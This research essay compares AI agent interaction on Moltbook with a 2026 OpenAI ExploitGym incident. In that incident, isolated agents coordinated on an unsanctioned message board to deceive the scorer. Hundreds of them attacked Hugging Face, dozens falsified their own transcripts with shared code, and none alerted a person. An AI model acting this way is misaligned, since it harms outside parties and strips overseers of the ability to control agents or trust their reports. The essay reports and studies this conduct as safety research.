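Comments alone don't show adaptation. Li measured how quickly a thread's original characteristics faded as agents replied to one another. The half-life was 0.58 reply levels in threads started by people and 0.72 in threads started by autonomous agents. If the decay is exponential, about 30% and 38% of the original characteristics, respectively, remain after one reply. This is evidence against long chains of influence within a thread, but an agent could still have saved something to its memory file and used it elsewhere.

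Some similarities between agents may come from shared instructions. Moltbook supplies a file named SKILL.md, which includes suggestions for what to post. Posts that followed the suggestions received 4.9 times as much engagement as others.

*Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* also found that no agents stayed central in the daily network of comments, and its data rule out a shortage of agents or activity as the reason. The agents had no shared task, so they had little reason to organise around a coordinator.

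### How much people wrote or steered

Every Moltbook agent starts from text that a person wrote. *When Agents Talk* (2026) describes configuration files that set an agent's beliefs, personality and posting rules, and concludes that the agents resemble programmable personas more than independent actors. Some owners give detailed instructions, while others leave the model more freedom.

It is also hard to tell who is posting. According to Li, the security company Wiz found about 17,000 human accounts behind a claimed 1.5 million agents, and the news site 404 Media found that people could post as any agent. The busiest account studied in *Frame Entrepreneurs in an AI Agent Community* (2026) made 6,384 posts in 15 days, or about one every three and a half minutes. That rate suggests automation, but the study didn't verify that the accounts belonged to agents.

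Li used the gaps between each account's posts to try to separate agents running on a regular schedule from agents prompted by people. Each account's score is the standard deviation of its gaps divided by their mean. An account with gaps of 4, 4, 3 and 5 hours scores about 0.2, while one with gaps of 1, 1, 1 and 13 hours scores above 1. Of 9,838 accounts with at least five posts, Li classified the 15.3% that scored below 0.5 as autonomous and the 54.8% that scored above 1 as human-influenced. The remaining 29.9% were unclear.

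A 44-hour shutdown gave this method some support, because owners had to log their agents back in afterwards. In the first six hours after the restart, 87.7% of the accounts that posted had irregular timing, compared with 36.9% overall. This suggests their owners were paying closer attention, though not necessarily writing the posts. The timing scores had no significant association with promotional wording or with the owners' Twitter profiles. Even an agent that posts exactly every four hours may be following a detailed script. The 54.8% is therefore a rough estimate of the share of accounts that people prompted at irregular times, and it doesn't measure how much text people wrote.

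Moltbook's most famous posts, including claims of consciousness and a religion called Crustafarianism, are weak evidence that agents influenced one another. Li traced six viral phenomena and found none that clearly began with an autonomous agent.

### What the OpenAI agents told each other

ExploitGym tests whether a model can use a specified software flaw to break into a program. In July 2026, OpenAI ran it with tens of thousands of agents, each supposed to work alone. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) confirms that the isolation failed.

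In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found that about 1,200 agents exchanged over 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned message board. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, which evaluates AI systems, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, which studies AI safety.

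The agents on the board had a strong reason to pool their work. Some ExploitGym tasks are impossible by accident, because the specified flaw doesn't allow a break-in. According to OpenAI's August 2026 technical report, 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any model. Those tasks made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks discussed on the board. An agent with an impossible task could pass only by deceiving the automated scorer, and a general way to do that would help every other agent with an impossible task.

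Wijk and colleagues sorted the board's contents by their wording, so these counts for 7 to 13 July are approximate:

| Kind of item | Number |
|---|---|
| Information and ideas, including replies | 37,386 |
| Questions and requests | 19,261 |
| Results | 6,716 |
| Files | 5,161 |
| Coordination, such as assignments and vetoes | 3,810 |
| Automated logs | 3,115 |

At least 24,778 messages named their sender or recipient, and the true number is probably much higher. Agents sometimes had extended exchanges. They often seemed to understand messages that were too short to make sense on their own. Wijk and colleagues suggest that this may be because the agents were copies of the same or similar models working on similar tasks. About 95% of the agents ran on one internal research model and about 5% on GPT-5.6 Sol.

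The agents also shared a mistaken belief that the scorer would read their transcripts and reject any answer they had obtained improperly. Wijk and colleagues understand that OpenAI ran no such check, so the agents could have passed by submitting the answers they had worked out within hours. Much of the agents' later work, including the attack, was an attempt to get around the check they expected. The belief came from the published ExploitGym paper, and days of discussion among copies didn't correct it.

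### How they divided the work

Some agents acted as leads, though no person or program had appointed them. About ten hours after the board began, an agent with a large remaining budget found that the board's founder had the same task. The founder sent this second agent a file of findings and unfinished projects, and the second agent then issued hundreds of assignments. While active, it sent roughly 10% of all assignments on the board, and the agents that accepted them often passed parts on to others. In a random sample of 30 agents, nine had received work that originated with the second agent.

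Agents also agreed on signals such as HOLD and VETO to avoid interfering with one another. In one case, a shared file disappeared while the agent responsible for it was silent. A teammate with a copy looked up how the group had handled an earlier case, announced a countdown, and restored the file when nobody objected. The responsible agent later thanked the teammate and left it in charge of the file. The signals didn't always work. For example, one agent announced a riskier plan and gave the others about 40 seconds to object.

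Some of the work was possible only because agents accepted a loss for the group. Recruiters looked for agents with little budget left and persuaded them to run tests that could ruin their chances of passing. Several of these agents crashed or ended their runs, but gave the others useful information. An agent working alone could not have used the result of a test that ended its run.

### Whether later agents built on earlier findings

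The transcripts contain clear cases of one agent using another's work. For example, the coordinator read the founder's file and reasoned that it could skip an inspection its predecessor had already done.

Personal mailboxes on the board show both correlated behaviour and adaptation. One agent created a mailbox on 9 July, and nobody used it. About five hours later, a second agent created one to solve a similar problem, apparently without knowing about the first. The second mailbox may show only that two copies had the same idea. The next day, another agent adapted its behaviour after inspecting an existing mailbox, reasoning that it would copy the convention.

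A method for falsifying parts of an agent's own transcript spread in a similar way. At least three agents seem to have found a version independently, but few others adopted it until one agent posted reusable code with instructions. By the end of that day, at least 30 agents had altered their transcripts. Other agents posted improvements over the next two days.

Agents also built on wrong findings. Their working environments sometimes reset without warning, and one agent thought it had found a regular pattern. It messaged other agents and persuaded them to hurry their plans before the next reset. The reset didn't come when predicted, and the change made their plans worse.

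### Who joined the attack, and why

Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack and were still active, over 90% joined it, some perhaps only briefly, and at most about 50 stayed out. The share taking part rose from about 20% after one agent reported an early success. About 500 of the board's 1,200 agents didn't take part, but some of them had probably finished before the attack began, which makes this a worse measure of how many stayed out.

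Wijk and colleagues describe one agent that refused entirely because it judged the activity malicious. Many others recognised that the attack was outside their task but continued. A few limited what they did. One agent asked the board whether it could email a dataset's owner, another vetoed the idea as social engineering, and the first complied. The investigators found three to six agents that considered alerting a person, but none that tried.

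Wijk and colleagues concluded that the main motive was to learn how the scorer worked. In the transcripts of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, an AI classifier found these reasons, and one agent could have several:

| Reason in the agent's transcript | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Task solutions or records of other attempts | 89 |
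| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| An assignment or division of labour | 25 |
| Resetting the program under attack | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

Only a quarter of these agents cited an assignment, so most seem to have joined without another agent directing them. The classifier labeled interest in the scorer as the main motive for about 60% and interest in solutions or records for about 30%. OpenAI's report puts more weight on the search for solutions. The two motives are hard to separate because a record of an earlier attempt might contain both a solution and clues about scoring.

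### What the investigators could not establish

The three investigators spent six days at OpenAI and had about 1,300 transcripts, many millions of tokens long. They estimate that they had data on a little over 90% of the relevant activity on the main board. Agents also communicated elsewhere. About 7% of the transcripts contained falsified steps, though all the cases the investigators found were small tests.

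They relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to read most of the material, although copies of the same model had taken part in the attack. The model made errors that they missed for some time, and it tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agent it was reading about. They couldn't rule out that it had misled them deliberately. The counts of motives above depend on its reading.

The investigators also couldn't measure how much the messages affected what agents did. They had a classifier rate, from 1 to 5, how much each important message changed its reader's actions. These ratings help find influential messages but don't replace the replacement test, which the investigators couldn't run on the main model because OpenAI had deactivated it and restricted access.

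It is also unclear how much the cooperation helped. Wijk and colleagues believe the group reached milestones that even long-running single agents could not have reached, but by 13 July the agents had found no general method of deceiving the scorer. Many agents, including the attack's main coordinators, stopped at the same moment early on 12 July, and the investigators don't know why.

### What a shared goal adds to an open channel

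| | Moltbook | OpenAI incident |
|---|---|---|
| Models | Chosen by many owners | About 95% copies of one model |
| Common goal | None | A passing score on impossible tasks |
| When agents were active | Often every four hours or more | Throughout runs that could last for days |
| Coordination | No stable anchors in the network | Several coordinators, with assignments and vetoes |
| Use of earlier work | Threads faded within a reply or two | Agents reused notes, code and conventions |

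On Moltbook, agents could write to thousands of others and posted many comments, but they showed little sign of lasting adaptation. In the OpenAI incident, one agent's finding could help hundreds of others, and agents divided work and changed plans in response to messages. Much of the difference is probably because the agents in the OpenAI incident shared a goal. OpenAI's figures give some support for this explanation. Agents in the incident had access to the same board, but never-solved tasks came up on it about 47 times as often as other tasks, relative to the number of each (93/198 against 7/700).

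The goal was only part of the explanation. Agents with larger reasoning budgets were also more likely to use the board, and agents given impossible tasks had more time to find it. OpenAI had trained its models to work together through an official collaboration tool, similar to the approved peer messaging in coding products. In rare cases, training had also rewarded agents for using improvised channels. This training may have made the internal model unusually willing to cooperate with any agent it found.

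A builder could separate these causes by giving groups of identical agents the same board and budget. Half the groups would get tasks where one agent's finding helps the others, and half would get unrelated tasks. Replacing individual messages in both halves would show how much the shared goal changes an agent's response to what it reads.
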